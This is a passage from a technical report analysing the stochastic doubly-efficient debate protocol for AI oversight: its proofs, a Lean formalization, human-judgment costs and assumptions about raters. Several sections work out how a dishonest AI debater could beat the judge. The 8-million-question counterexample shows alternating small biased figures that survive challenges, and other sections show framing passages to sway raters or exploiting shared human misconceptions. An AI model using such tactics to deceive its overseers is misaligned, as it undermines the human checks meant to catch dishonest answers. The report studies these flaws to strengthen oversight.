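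To limit such biases, Holland and colleagues give B a second kind of challenge that covers the most recent W steps together. The judge samples the oracle at each of these steps and averages the differences between the samples and A's figures, counting overstatements and understatements with opposite signs. The limit for this average is the usual 1/(4d) divided by √W, so with 100 steps it is ten times stricter. Holland and colleagues prove that if A shifts its figures by at least 1/(d√W), it wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased A with the right answer still wins at least 60% of the time.

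This guarantee covers a shift of 1/(16d) only if W is at least 256, and the judge then needs more than 500 times as many human answers as for an ordinary challenge. A could also alternate between overstating and understating, so that its errors cancel in the average.

### When A also supplies the plan

In the caffeine example, the researcher knows how to do the review and needs help only with doing it. People will often want an AI system to come up with the plan as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call problems of this kind "arguably the most important for safety", because they include cases where a system proposes a course of action and argues at length that it will have the desired outcome.

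For these cases, the protocol adds one move at the start, in which A submits a witness. In complexity theory, a witness is extra information that makes it possible to check an answer. A completed sudoku grid, for example, is a witness that the puzzle has a solution. The debate then follows the same rules, with the witness as part of the input.

The researcher can now ask whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and request a plan for finding out, a step-by-step justification of the plan, and its results. The witness is the plan and its justification. The computation first checks that every step of both is clearly correct, then carries out the plan. It therefore consults the oracle about the quality of the plan as well as about individual studies, and B can challenge A's figures on either.

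Theorem 7.2 in the paper extends the guarantee to this version. It applies to problems where at least one witness gives an acceptance probability above 2/3 if the right answer is yes, and every witness gives one below 1/3 if the right answer is no. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, with the same limits on human judgments and computing time as when the researcher supplies the plan. In the proof, when the answer is yes, A submits a good witness and plays honestly. When the answer is no, the computation usually ends in no whatever witness A submits, and B plays exactly as it would if the researcher had written the plan.

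The theorem greatly widens the range of tasks, from those people can write instructions for to those where they could check a solution if given one. But it doesn't count the work of finding that solution (the witness), which can be far harder than checking it. An honest A that can't find a solution will lose even if one exists, so A's defeat doesn't show that the problem has no solution.

The K-Lipschitz condition is also harder to meet. It must hold for every witness, because a dishonest A would submit the witness on which small errors have the greatest effect. Checking every step of a justification is a logical AND, so a long justification may need the kind of redundancy Chen and colleagues suggest.

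The theorem's second condition is also demanding. If A can write a bad plan that most people would approve at every step, the plan has a high probability of being accepted. The correct answer under the theory is then yes, and B has no false probability claim to challenge.

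## The proof that honesty is favoured

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whichever side it is on and whatever its opponent does. Their Theorem 6.2 states this as completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, and it applies to every yes-or-no problem that a K-Lipschitz computation can settle. If the debaters repeat the debate 101 times and the judge goes by the majority, the verdict is right about 98% of the time.

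Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect this to training by describing the debate as a zero-sum game in which A's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts. The debater with the right answer can get the larger share of the payoff by playing honestly, so training two systems to win should favour honesty. The theorem doesn't prove that honest play is the only way to win.

The proof treats A's stated figures as if they came from a slightly different population of people. This step has a gap, because a dishonest A can win almost every debate under the published rules if a computation asks the same question many times. A stricter definition of K closes the gap.

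### How accurate the samples are

The honest debaters and the judge all estimate probabilities by sampling, so the proof begins with a bound on sampling error. If N independent answers each have probability p of being yes, the chance that the fraction of yeses misses p by s or more is less than

2e^(−s²N/3).

This is a form of the Chernoff bound. At each step, an honest debater simulates 192d² ln(100T) answers. Setting s to 1/(8d) makes the exponent −ln(100T), so the chance of missing by that much is below 2/(100T), or 1/(50T). Over all T steps, the chance of any such miss is below 1/50.

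The judge tests only one step and can use a smaller sample of 192d² ln 100 real answers. The chance that its estimate is off by 1/(8d) or more is also below 1/50. The printed proof has 48 instead of 192 in the exponent of this bound, but the result is right. When K is 1, 1/(8d) is about 0.08 percentage points.

### When the right answer is yes

Suppose A is honest and B is not. B can't influence the random draws, so all it can do is challenge A's figure. That figure is almost certainly within 1/(8d) of the truth, and the judge's sample probably is too. When both are, they differ by less than 1/(4d), the judge's limit. A therefore wins a challenge with probability above 49/50.

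If B never challenges, the debate runs the computation with A's stated probabilities in place of the oracle's. The proof treats them as the probabilities of an imaginary "comparison oracle". Each stated probability is within 1/d of the true one, so by the K-Lipschitz condition the acceptance probability falls by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

B can also wait and challenge only when the debate is going badly for it. To cover every such strategy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use backward induction. They start at the last step, where the verdict is the final entry, and work towards the first. At each earlier step, they combine the lower bounds they already have on A's chance of winning after each of the two possible entries.

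For example, suppose A states 75% and would go on to win 90% of the time after a yes and 20% of the time after a no. Its chance of winning is now 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 72.5%. In general, let p be A's figure and let W1 and W0 be its chances after a yes and a no. B can replace either with the result of a challenge, which A wins at least 49 times in 50, so A's chance is at least

p · min(W1, 49/50) + (1 − p) · min(W0, 49/50).

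The minimums make this awkward to carry through T steps. The proof avoids them by comparing the debate with an altered computation that changes a final yes to a no with probability 1/50. The altered computation's chance of ending in yes is never above 49/50, so a challenge can't push A's chance of winning below the altered computation's chance of yes.

The alteration multiplies the final bound by 49/50. Possible bad estimates multiply it by (1 − 1/(50T))^T, which is also at least 49/50. Since the acceptance probability is above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, A's chance of winning is at least

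(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² = 0.66 × 0.9604 ≈ 0.634,

which is above 3/5.

### When the right answer is no

Now B is honest, and A can state any figures. B challenges when its estimate differs from A's figure by at least 1/(2d). The proof divides A's possible errors at a given step into three bands.

| Error in A's figure | When K is 1 | What B does | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3/(8d) | Below 0.25 points | Almost never challenges | The debate continues |
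| From 3/(8d) to 3/(4d) | 0.25 to 0.5 points | May or may not challenge | B almost always wins a challenge; otherwise the debate continues |
| 3/(4d) or more | 0.5 points or more | Almost always challenges | B almost always wins |

If A's error is below 3/(8d), B challenges only if its estimate differs from the truth by more than 1/(8d). This happens with probability below 1/(50T) at each step, so it adds at most 1/50 to A's chance of winning over the whole debate.

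In the middle band, B's estimate could fall on either side of its threshold, so B may or may not challenge. If B challenges, A wins only if the judge's sample misses the truth by more than 1/(8d), which happens with probability below 1/50. If B doesn't challenge, A's figure is still within 1/d of the truth, and the comparison oracle covers it just as it covers a small error.

An error of 3/(4d) or more goes unchallenged with probability below 1/(50T), and A wins a challenge with probability below 1/50, so A's chance of winning is below 1/25.

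The proof again uses an altered computation, which this time changes a final no to a yes one time in 25. Its chance of ending in yes is always at least 1/25, so A never does better by making a large error than the bound for the altered computation already allows. The final sum is

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = (50 + 1 + 6 + 3)/150 = 2/5.

The first term is the highest possible acceptance probability when the right answer is no. The second is the most that A is supposed to gain from errors too small for B to catch reliably. The third comes from the altered computation, and the fourth from challenges that B makes by mistake.

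### A question asked 8 million times

The second term depends on how the proof builds the comparison oracle. Working backwards, the proof takes the oracle from the following step and changes only the probability of yes for the current question, setting it to A's figure. This works if the computation queries the oracle on each question only once, but it may repeat a question and get a fresh, independent answer each time. A can also state a different figure each time, which a single oracle can't match because it has one fixed probability for each question.

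The following counterexample is this report's own calculation. Suppose opinion on a question is evenly split, and a computation collects 8 million answers to it. The computation outputs yes if the odd-numbered answers contain at least 2,001 more yeses than the even-numbered ones. The difference between the two counts averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. The computation therefore has about an 8% chance of outputting yes, so the right answer is no.

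This computation meets the K-Lipschitz condition with K = 1. If another oracle gives the question a different probability p, that probability applies to odd-numbered and even-numbered answers alike. The average difference is therefore still zero, and its standard deviation, √(8,000,000 × p(1 − p)), is largest when p is one half. Moving p away from one half can only make a yes less likely, and even K = 0.2 would satisfy the definition. With K = 1, d = 150, and the judge accepts a figure if it is within about 0.17 percentage points of the sample.

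A now states 50.08% at every odd-numbered question and 49.92% at every even-numbered one. Each figure is 0.08 points off. The judge's sample of almost 20 million answers has a standard error of about 0.01 points, so A practically always survives a challenge. If B lets the debate run, the expected difference between the two counts is

4,000,000 × (0.5008 − 0.4992) = 6,400.

That is more than three standard deviations above 2,000, so the debate ends in yes about 99.9% of the time. A therefore wins more than 99% of debates whatever B does, although the theorem guarantees at most 40%.

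The proof doesn't account for this because each change to the comparison oracle overwrites the one before. Once the proof has worked back to the first question, the oracle returns yes with probability 50.08% all 8 million times. With that oracle, the computation still ends in yes only about 8% of the time.

A doesn't need millions of questions to gain an advantage. Suppose there are 40,000 questions, and the overall answer is yes if the odd-numbered answers include at least 45 more yeses than the even-numbered ones. The true chance of a yes is just under 33%, and K = 1 still satisfies the definition. If A states 50.14% for odd-numbered questions and 49.86% for even-numbered ones, the debate ends in yes about 55% of the time, and a challenge still almost always fails. The multi-step challenge that Holland and colleagues propose also fails to catch alternating errors like these.

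The gap matters only for soundness. An honest A states the average of its simulated answers. If the simulations have no systematic bias, the errors in this average are zero in expectation, so each entry is yes with exactly the true probability and the backward induction works with the true oracle. A's chance of winning is then at least (49/50)(2/3) − 1/50, or about 63%, even without the K-Lipschitz condition.

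Many ordinary computations are also safe. Under a fixed rule such as a majority vote, an extra yes can move the result towards yes but never away from it. A then does best by exaggerating every figure in the same direction, and a fixed shift of the oracle's probabilities can reproduce that. Asking many people the same question and taking the majority, as Chen and colleagues suggest, is therefore safe. The 8-million-question rule is different because a yes moves the result towards yes at odd-numbered steps and away from it at even-numbered ones.

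### Repairing the definition of K

The simplest fix is to let the comparison oracle give the same question different probabilities at different steps. K must then bound the effect of every such set of errors, including the one A used above.

For n questions of this kind, shifting the odd-numbered probabilities up by e and the even-numbered ones down by e moves the average difference by n times e. The standard deviation is √n/2, so the shift is 2e√n standard deviations. With the threshold again at about 1.4 standard deviations, the largest ratio of the change in acceptance probability to e is about 0.64√n. For 8 million questions, K is therefore about 1,800 instead of 1.

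With this K, the judge's limit shrinks to about one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and A can no longer gain more than the proof allows. The repaired theorem is correct for this computation but has no practical use, because the judge would need more than 60 trillion answers to test one figure, while the computation itself uses only 8 million.

Numbering the steps isn't enough for every computation, because A can also base its figures on earlier answers. Suppose a computation asks different questions in pairs, opinion on each is evenly split, and the result depends on how many pairs get matching answers. If A overstates both probabilities of a yes in a pair by 0.001, regardless of earlier answers, the chance of a match rises by only 0.000002. If A instead overstates the second probability by 0.001 after a yes and understates it by 0.001 after a no, the chance rises by 0.001. A would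 need a very large number of pairs to benefit from this, but a general proof has to cover it.

The comparison oracle should therefore depend on the whole history of the debate. The backward induction then works, because each of A's figures belongs to one history and changing it doesn't affect the others. The general bound, that K never needs to be more than about T, still holds too. Its proof replaces the answers one at a time and doesn't require a repeated question to have the same probability each time.

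Holland and colleagues rely on this stronger property in their proofs. They state that if every probability in a K-Lipschitz computation changes by at most 1/d, even if the changes are random and depend on the history, the acceptance probability stays within K/d of its true value. They call this a direct consequence of the Lipschitz property, but the 8-million-question example shows that it doesn't follow from the printed definition. It therefore has to be part of the definition.

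Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same replacement step in the 2024 conference version, and their preprint's submission history lists only the original version from November 2023. Repeated questions are also a problem elsewhere in debate theory. In discussing a related protocol, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that overlapping oracle queries from different parts of a computation are an obstacle to a possible fix.

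### Steps that need no human judgment

The replacement step also fails at mechanical steps. The computation doesn't query the oracle at these steps, so no comparison oracle can reproduce an error in A's figure. This is why A can cheat in the earlier example of 10,000 entries. A history-dependent oracle solves this only if errors at mechanical steps also count towards K, which would make K very large for long calculations.

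Requiring exact figures at these steps, as suggested earlier, repairs the proof. An honest A already meets this requirement, because every simulation of a mechanical step gives the same result. An honest B can detect any deviation by doing the step itself. Mechanical steps then add no error to the proof.

Some computations also include random steps of their own, such as choosing a study at random. The probability at such a step is known in advance, so A should state it exactly instead of estimating it from simulations.

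### The computer-checked proof

Irving and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Irving announced it in November 2023, calling the result "a fairly simple theorem". According to the paper, the main purpose of the work was to learn Lean. The formal proof shows that the noisy protocol is correct and counts the oracle queries each participant makes.

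The formal theorem gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5, whereas the paper gives soundness as 2/5, but the two statements agree. Irving explained that both formal figures are probabilities of success. When the right answer is no, an honest B wins with probability at least 3/5, so the judge accepts with probability at most 2/5, which is the bound in the paper.

The formal protocol also makes the random draw part of its code instead of adding the debaters' two numbers, so the computer did not check the argument that this sum gives a fair draw. One reason for the change may be that the formal proof uses only probability distributions with finitely many outcomes, which excludes a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The numerical constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those in the formal proof if in doubt.

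*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* states that it doesn't cover how much memory the participants need and that it counts only oracle queries as taking time. It therefore doesn't verify the paper's limits on the total running time of the debaters and the judge.

The formal definition of K-Lipschitz fixes the input, while the printed one takes the worst case over all inputs. The formal theorem therefore applies even if the computation is more sensitive on other inputs. This difference alone doesn't solve the problem with repeated questions.

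That problem depends on what information the oracle receives. In the code Irving posted, a question to the oracle is a list of bits of any length, and at each step A, B and the judge all receive the full list of earlier entries. The debate program takes the three participants and the number of steps as inputs, with no separate set of instructions for the computation. This suggests that the formal oracle also receives the full list and determines each new entry from it.

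If so, the formal theorem already includes the repair. The list grows by one entry per step, so no question is repeated, and the comparison oracle can give each history its own probability. The 8-million-question computation would then have a K of at least 1,800, and A's strategy would not contradict the theorem. Mechanical steps would also be questions to the oracle, with a probability of 0 or 1, so errors in them would count towards K.

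The computer check would then confirm a theorem about a narrower class of computations than the paper's. A designer who calculates K from the printed definition, with one probability per question and no errors at mechanical steps, can't rely on the check.

Later formal work on the project covers a different topic. *Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, 2025) describes a Lean proof about learning a small model whose predictions are indistinguishable from real outcomes under a given set of tests. Irving intends to use it in later AI safety theory.

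## How many human judgments the guarantee costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debate can check long computations with "only a constant amount of human judgement". This amount doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be large. In the noisy protocol, one challenge takes about 20 million human answers to the same question when K is 1, and the number grows with the square of K.

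### The three costs in the theorem

Theorem 6.2 bounds the debaters' computing time, the judge's time and the number of human judgments. T is again the number of steps, and l is the length of a question to the oracle.

| Cost | Order of growth | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each honest debater | K² T log T | Estimating a probability at every step |
| Time for the judge | K² + l log T | Counting answers and reading the disputed step |
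| Human judgments | K² | Testing one stated figure |

The number of human judgments doesn't depend directly on T because people answer questions about at most one step. It depends on how precisely the judge has to test A's figure for that step, which K determines. A longer computation therefore needs more judgments only if its K is larger.

The judge also has to look up the earlier entries that the disputed step depends on. There can be up to l of them, and it takes about log T bits to give the position of one entry among T, which explains the term l log T. A human answer counts as a single step here, however long the person takes to give it.

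An honest debater estimates a probability at each of the T steps, so the total number of answers it simulates includes a factor of T. The extra factor of log T arises because the proof requires the risk of a bad estimate at each step to stay below 1/(50T), a limit that gets stricter as the transcript gets longer. This risk falls exponentially as the sample grows, so the number of simulated answers per step only has to grow about as fast as log T. When K is 1, the debater simulates about 50 million answers per step for a transcript of 1,000 steps, or 50 billion in total. For a transcript of a million steps, it simulates about 80 million per step, or 80 trillion in total. A model that can state an accurate probability outright could skip the simulations, but the theorem doesn't assume this ability.

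### Twenty million answers

The judge draws 192d² ln 100 samples, where d is 150K. For K = 1 this is

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

For K = 10, the number of human judgments is about 2 billion. If each answer takes one minute, 19.9 million answers take about 330,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 166 people. Deciding whether a study of caffeine has a clear methodological flaw would take much longer than a minute. In the legal contract example, each rater reads only a small part of the document, but 20 million raters have to read that same part.

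Loose bounds in the proof account for much of this number. Replacing the proof's Chernoff bound with Hoeffding's inequality changes the exponent from −s²N/3 to −2s²N. This is six times as large, so a sixth of the sample gives the same guarantee. The judge then needs to give 32d² ln 100 answers, or 3.3 million when K is 1.

The factor of 150 in d is also generous. It keeps the effect of undetected errors below 1/150, when the proof could tolerate much more. If d is 20K, an honest A with the right answer wins at least

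(2/3 − 1/20) × (49/50)² ≈ 59%

of the time, and a dishonest A wins at most

1/3 + 1/20 + 1/25 + 1/50 ≈ 44%.

The honest debater still wins more often than not, and for K = 1 the judge needs about 59,000 answers per challenge. The debaters' task also gets easier, because their estimates only need to be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.08.

| K | Published constants | With Hoeffding's inequality | With Hoeffding's inequality and d = 20K |
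|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 million | 3.3 million | 59,000 |
| 10 | 2 billion | 330 million | 5.9 million |
| 100 | 200 billion | 33 billion | 590 million |

The computer-checked proof uses its own constants, and *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* counts each participant's queries separately. Changing the constants raises or lowers the numbers in each column, but they still grow a hundredfold when K grows tenfold.

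### Why K is squared

Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 1/2 and another with probability 1/2 + e. After N flips of each, the expected numbers of heads differ by Ne, and each count has a standard deviation of about √N/2. We can tell the coins apart reliably only if Ne is larger than this variation, so N has to be of order 1/e², which means that halving e quadruples the number of flips needed.

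The judge faces the same problem when it tests A's figure. It should accept a figure that is off by 1/(8d) and reject one that is off by 3/(8d), so it must distinguish probabilities that differ by 1/(4d). With d = 150 and opinion evenly split, the best test on a sample of fixed size needs about 1.5 million answers to be right 98% of the time in both cases. The 3.3 million from Hoeffding's inequality is only a little over twice this minimum. Since d is proportional to K, the number of answers needed is proportional to K².

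A judge who counts answers as they come in can often stop sooner. If A claims that 90% of people would find a flaw and the true figure is 75%, 200 answers are usually enough to refute the claim. But this doesn't help much when A's figure is accurate and a dishonest B challenges it, because the judge then has to rule out much smaller errors.

Other debate protocols can't avoid the K² either if the judge can learn about people's opinions only by asking randomly chosen people. One example is a computation that asks the same question n times and reports the majority answer. The share of people who say yes is 1/2 + 0.22/√n in one population and 1/2 − 0.22/√n in another. For large n, these small margins are enough to make the right answer yes in the first population and no in the second.

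Now suppose that in the first population a dishonest B argues exactly as an honest B would in the second, and that in the second population a dishonest A argues exactly as an honest A would in the first. The judge then sees the same debate in both cases and can tell the populations apart only from real human answers. By the argument about coins, it needs a number of answers proportional to n. To favour the honest side by even 3/5 to 2/5, it needs at least about n/5. K is about 0.8√n for this computation, so n is about 1.6K², and the number of human answers needed is of order K² under any rules of debate.

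Using a fixed panel avoids this bound. If the whole population is 5,000 raters, and each always answers a given question the same way, the judge can ask every rater once and learn the exact percentage. A challenge then requires at most 5,000 answers, however large K is. With a panel of one, this becomes the noiseless protocol. The debaters still have to predict the panel's split to within a fraction of 1/d, though, and the result depends on what these 5,000 people think, which may differ from what people in general think.

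### When a debate saves human effort

Instead of holding a debate, developers could carry out the computation with real people, asking one person at each step that requires judgment. This takes at most T answers and gives the right result at least two thirds of the time. If a challenge costs c times K² answers, the debate is certain to be cheaper only when

cK² < T, or K < √(T/c).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore claim savings whenever K grows more slowly than the square root of T. They consider constant K the most interesting case.

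With the published constants and K = 1, T must exceed about 20 million. Mechanical steps require no human effort under either method, so in practice the computation must contain more than about 20 million human judgments. A review of the research on caffeine might contain a few hundred. The threshold is still 59,000 with d = 20K and the sharper inequality.

Debate with the published constants never saves human answers on a majority vote over evenly split questions. K² is about 0.64n for such a vote, so a challenge requires about 13 million times as many answers as asking all n questions, however large n is. Better constants would lower this ratio, but by the argument about two populations, no debate can decide such a vote with fewer than about n/5 human answers.

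A small K isn't enough to make a debate worthwhile. The rule that reports one answer chosen at random has a K of 1, but anyone can carry it out by asking one person. The chain of 1,000 links with 25 answers per link has a K of about 4 and takes 25,000 answers to run directly. One challenge requires about 320 million answers with the published constants and about 940,000 with d = 20K. Adding redundancy makes the chain less sensitive to error, but running a chain of this length directly still takes fewer answers than debating it.

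Debate can save human effort on computations that include a very large number of judgments and still have a small K, but these computations also require the most work from the debaters. If a computation consists of 20 million human judgments and K is 1, each honest debater simulates nearly two quadrillion answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about extending the theory, raises the related concern that an AI system may solve a problem by a short method that people can't follow, while the version that people can check step by step is as long as the system's entire training data. If the guarantee required work proportional to T, it would then be useless in practice.

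All these comparisons assume that B makes a challenge. If it doesn't, the judge answers no questions, so the average number of judgments could be far lower. But the rules give B little reason not to challenge. If B expects to lose anyway, it gives up nothing by challenging an accurate figure, and the judge then has to answer a full sample of questions. Developers could discourage this with a small penalty for failed challenges, which would rarely affect an honest B.

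### Raising 60% to 99%

An honest debater that wins 60% of debates still loses 40% of them. Irving explains that the probability of success only has to be above one half, as in the definition of BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve efficiently with a small chance of error. Repeating the debate makes up for the small margin but requires more human judgments.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority result of n independent debates is wrong with probability at most e^(−2n(0.1)²), where 0.1 is the honest side's margin over one half. To get this below 1%, n must be at least 4.605/0.02, or about 230. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution reduces this to about 130. Each further tenfold reduction in the error probability adds about 115 debates under Hoeffding's bound, so 99.9% reliability takes about 345.

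If B challenges in all 230 debates, the published constants require about 4.6 billion human answers when K is 1. The sharper sampling bound reduces this to about 760 million. With d = 20K, the honest side's margin is smaller, so reaching 99% takes about 720 debates, but each challenge needs far fewer human answers and the total falls to about 42 million.

Repeating the direct method takes fewer runs because each run is right at least two thirds of the time. By the same inequality, 83 runs are enough for 99% reliability. If developers want that from both methods, the threshold at which a debate with the published constants starts to save human judgments rises from 20 million judgments to about 55 million.

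### The cost when answers are fixed

If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the judge needs at most one human answer, and this limit does not depend on K. *Debate is efficient with your time* studies how little a judge can read in this setting. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' messages together, to be sure of the right verdict. The debaters have unlimited computing power and can write messages of any length.

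The paper gets an upper bound by treating the computation as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. As in the noiseless protocol, one debater writes down every gate's output and the other gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which is log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits, 30 of which are the gate's number.

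This is close to the best possible. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so a judge who reads q bits can choose among fewer than 2^q positions. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must be able to read any of them, so q must be about 20. A judge who can choose positions at random and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, where n is the number of input bits that can affect the answer.

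These 20 or 33 bits measure how much the judge reads, so they aren't comparable with the 20 million human answers. They correspond more closely to the l log T in the judge's time, which the noisy protocol also requires. The K² is extra and comes from the noise. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how questions to people would affect its totals.

The single-machine protocols of Chen and colleagues also assume fixed answers. For robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, they need between one and K² human answers. A dishonest machine must falsify more than that fraction to change the result, so the judge can catch it by checking answers at random. If 1% are false, 390 checks find at least one of them 98% of the time. The number of checks is of order 1/ε, because a single false answer is enough to expose the machine. In the noisy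 protocol, one unexpected answer doesn't prove that the machine lied, so the judge has to estimate a frequency, which takes on the order of 1/e² human answers for an error of e.

Chen and colleagues' protocol needs on the order of 1/ε human judgments against a dishonest machine with limited computing power. If the machine's power is unlimited and later questions depend on earlier answers, the number of judgments also grows with the number of layers of such questions. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-machine protocol works for every computation with an oracle, so any such protocol has to restrict the computation or the oracle. For example, if the oracle is random and the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer. Another protocol by Chen and colleagues works for computations that aren't robust, but it requires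 the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be converted into this form, and the judge then needs to answer only one query if the machine has limited computing power.

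## What the oracle model assumes about people and debaters

The 60% guarantee is a theorem about stochastic oracles, so it applies to people only to the extent that they behave like stochastic oracles. Real raters follow the same news and share the same misconceptions, and language models predict their answers far less precisely than the proof requires.

### Raters who have something in common

A stochastic oracle draws every answer independently. This makes a large sample precise, because the chance factors that lead one rater to say yes and another to say no average out. A larger sample doesn't remove influences that affect all the raters at once.

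Suppose a popular article criticises the first caffeine study. In weeks when people are sharing it, 76% of raters find a clear flaw in the study, and in other weeks 74% do. Both kinds of week are equally common, so an honest A states the long-run figure of 75%. If B challenges and the judge collects the whole sample in one week, the result will be close to 76% or 74%, about a point away from A's figure. The limit is 0.17 points when K is 1, so A loses every time. Asking more people that week doesn't help. The judge would have to spread the sample over nearly 200 weeks for A to survive 98% of challenges.

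The same uncertainty helps a dishonest A. If A claims 76%, the sample supports the claim half the time, even though B is right to object. Yet the correlation between two raters' answers in the same week is only about 0.0005, too small for an ordinary survey to detect.

The difficulty disappears if both debaters know whether people are sharing the article. The correct figure for that week is then 76% or 74%, and the raters' answers vary independently around it. In practice, the debaters would have to know about everything that sways the raters all at once.

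Hiding earlier answers can stop raters from copying one another, but it can't remove the influence of what they learned at school or read last month. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes human judges' biases as highly correlated over time and between judges.

Probabilities also change over time. A debater predicts opinion from what people said in its training data, so if opinion has since moved by a fifth of a percentage point, a figure that used to be right fails the judge's test.

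Holland and colleagues point out that the way truthful evidence is framed can shape how people interpret it. The formal model treats each wording as a separate question with its own probability. If the instructions let A choose which passages of a study the raters see, A can pick passages that lead 90% of them to find a flaw and then truthfully state 90%, leaving B no false figure to challenge.

Because the oracle picks a new person for every question, the model also leaves out correlations between one person's answers. Suppose 60% of people would say yes to each of 101 questions, and the computation reports the majority answer. With a different person for each question, the result is yes about 98% of the time. But if the same 60% say yes to every question, having one person answer all 101 gives a yes only 60% of the time, which is below the two thirds that the theory requires. The protocol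 can therefore return yes almost every time even when individual people would disagree with each other about the result.

Replacing the raters with AI systems could make correlation worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses handing safety research over to AI agents, notes that shared weights, data and training methods may make the agents' outputs more alike than those of different people. The paper's forum version adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence, so it may not work for such research.

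### When most people are wrong

Even independent raters can share a mistake. Suppose a study of caffeine reports a p-value of 0.04, and the judge asks whether this means there is a 4% chance that caffeine has no effect. The correct answer is no, but suppose 70% of people say yes.

When a randomly chosen person is wrong 70% of the time, asking more people and taking the majority answer makes errors more likely. The majority of 11 people is wrong about 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 people is wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

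The debate can't correct this, because the theory counts the popular answer as correct.

Such mistakes can also affect how researchers evaluate oversight methods. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors, and they reanalyse earlier work that had seemed to show that a simple oversight protocol helped.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible and say their theorem addresses this only partially, by allowing random answers. They leave two versions of the problem open. In one, the oracle may give arbitrary answers to a limited set of questions, which could be the ones that decide the result. In the other, the oracle gets randomly selected questions wrong.

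The second version is easier for the honest debater. For example, a conclusion might rest on the majority answer to 101 separate questions, all of which should get a yes. If each has a 10% chance of being one that people get wrong, the mistakes will almost never reach the 51 needed to reverse the conclusion. Someone who could choose which questions people get wrong would need only those 51, even if people answered millions of others correctly. Random mistakes also become dangerous if a debater learns where they are and can steer the computation towards them.

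Chen and colleagues partly answer the first version with single-machine protocols for robust computations. Li and colleagues have debaters test an argument's sensitivity directly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest distinguishing real disagreement from ignorance. A 50–50 split on whether a study is flawed can mean that people apply different standards, or that nobody understood the statistics and everyone guessed. A stochastic oracle gives the same probability in both cases.

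### Letting B overrule some answers

In a 2025 UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposed a way to handle human mistakes when designers don't know which questions people get wrong. The method starts from a computation that would be safe if people made no mistakes, or only random ones, and assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Where designers already know that people go wrong, they can hopefully use other methods.

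The proposed rule lets B choose a classifier that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. B may replace the human answer to any marked question with any other answer. If A's argument depends on a common misconception, an honest B can mark the affected questions and correct the answers.

A dishonest debater B can use the veto to replace correct answers, so debater A needs an argument that survives any such changes. According to the post, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when it has an argument that withstands an ε-fraction of errors.

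For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so B may overrule ten answers. B can defeat an argument that needs a yes to all of 101 questions by changing one answer, and can defeat a true conclusion that rests on a single human judgment the same way. A majority vote on 101 questions survives if people say yes to at least 61 of them.

The rule also has to specify which questions "a fraction of questions" is measured on. It could be the questions people normally face, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. People could be wrong on only 0.1% of ordinary questions and still be wrong on most of those that come up in debates. The fraction could instead be measured on the questions debaters ask. Designers can observe these, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

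A classifier that covers every possible question is also far too large for B to write down, so the post suggests saving a copy of B, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. To find out whether B may overrule an answer, the judge asks Cliff about that question, then resets Cliff to its saved state so that it can't adapt. The judge also tests Cliff on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. This check needs no human answers, because Cliff is an AI system.

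Cliff has to work out in advance which answers to reject, and this could be very hard. Building up the set of rejected answers during the debate might help, but the same question can come up in different branches of an argument, so there is no simple way to divide the allowance among them. The post also leaves open how much of the result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power, since B could then mark only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently.

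A commenter asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no known correct answers. One reply was to compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time, which works only for mistakes that the teams don't share. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That finds the strictest rule that still allows useful progress, but this rule may be too lenient for the mistakes people actually make.

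The commenter also worried that B could veto every answer relevant to a narrow topic. The commenter's example was an oracle that correctly answers whether a computer program eventually stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to any one program, so B could overrule all of those, and A could then win only by proving its case without the oracle.

If one in a million scientific questions is about caffeine studies, an ε of 0.1% lets B overrule every human judgment in the review. Measuring ε only on caffeine studies would prevent this, but designers would then have to know how often people are wrong about those studies.

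### How precisely language models predict people

The proof allows an honest debater an error of 1/(8d), which is 1/1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points, when K is 1. In the proof, very large simulated samples keep the error this small, but the Chernoff bound covers only random error. If simulated people say yes 80% of the time and real people 75% of the time, more simulations only bring the estimate closer to 80%.

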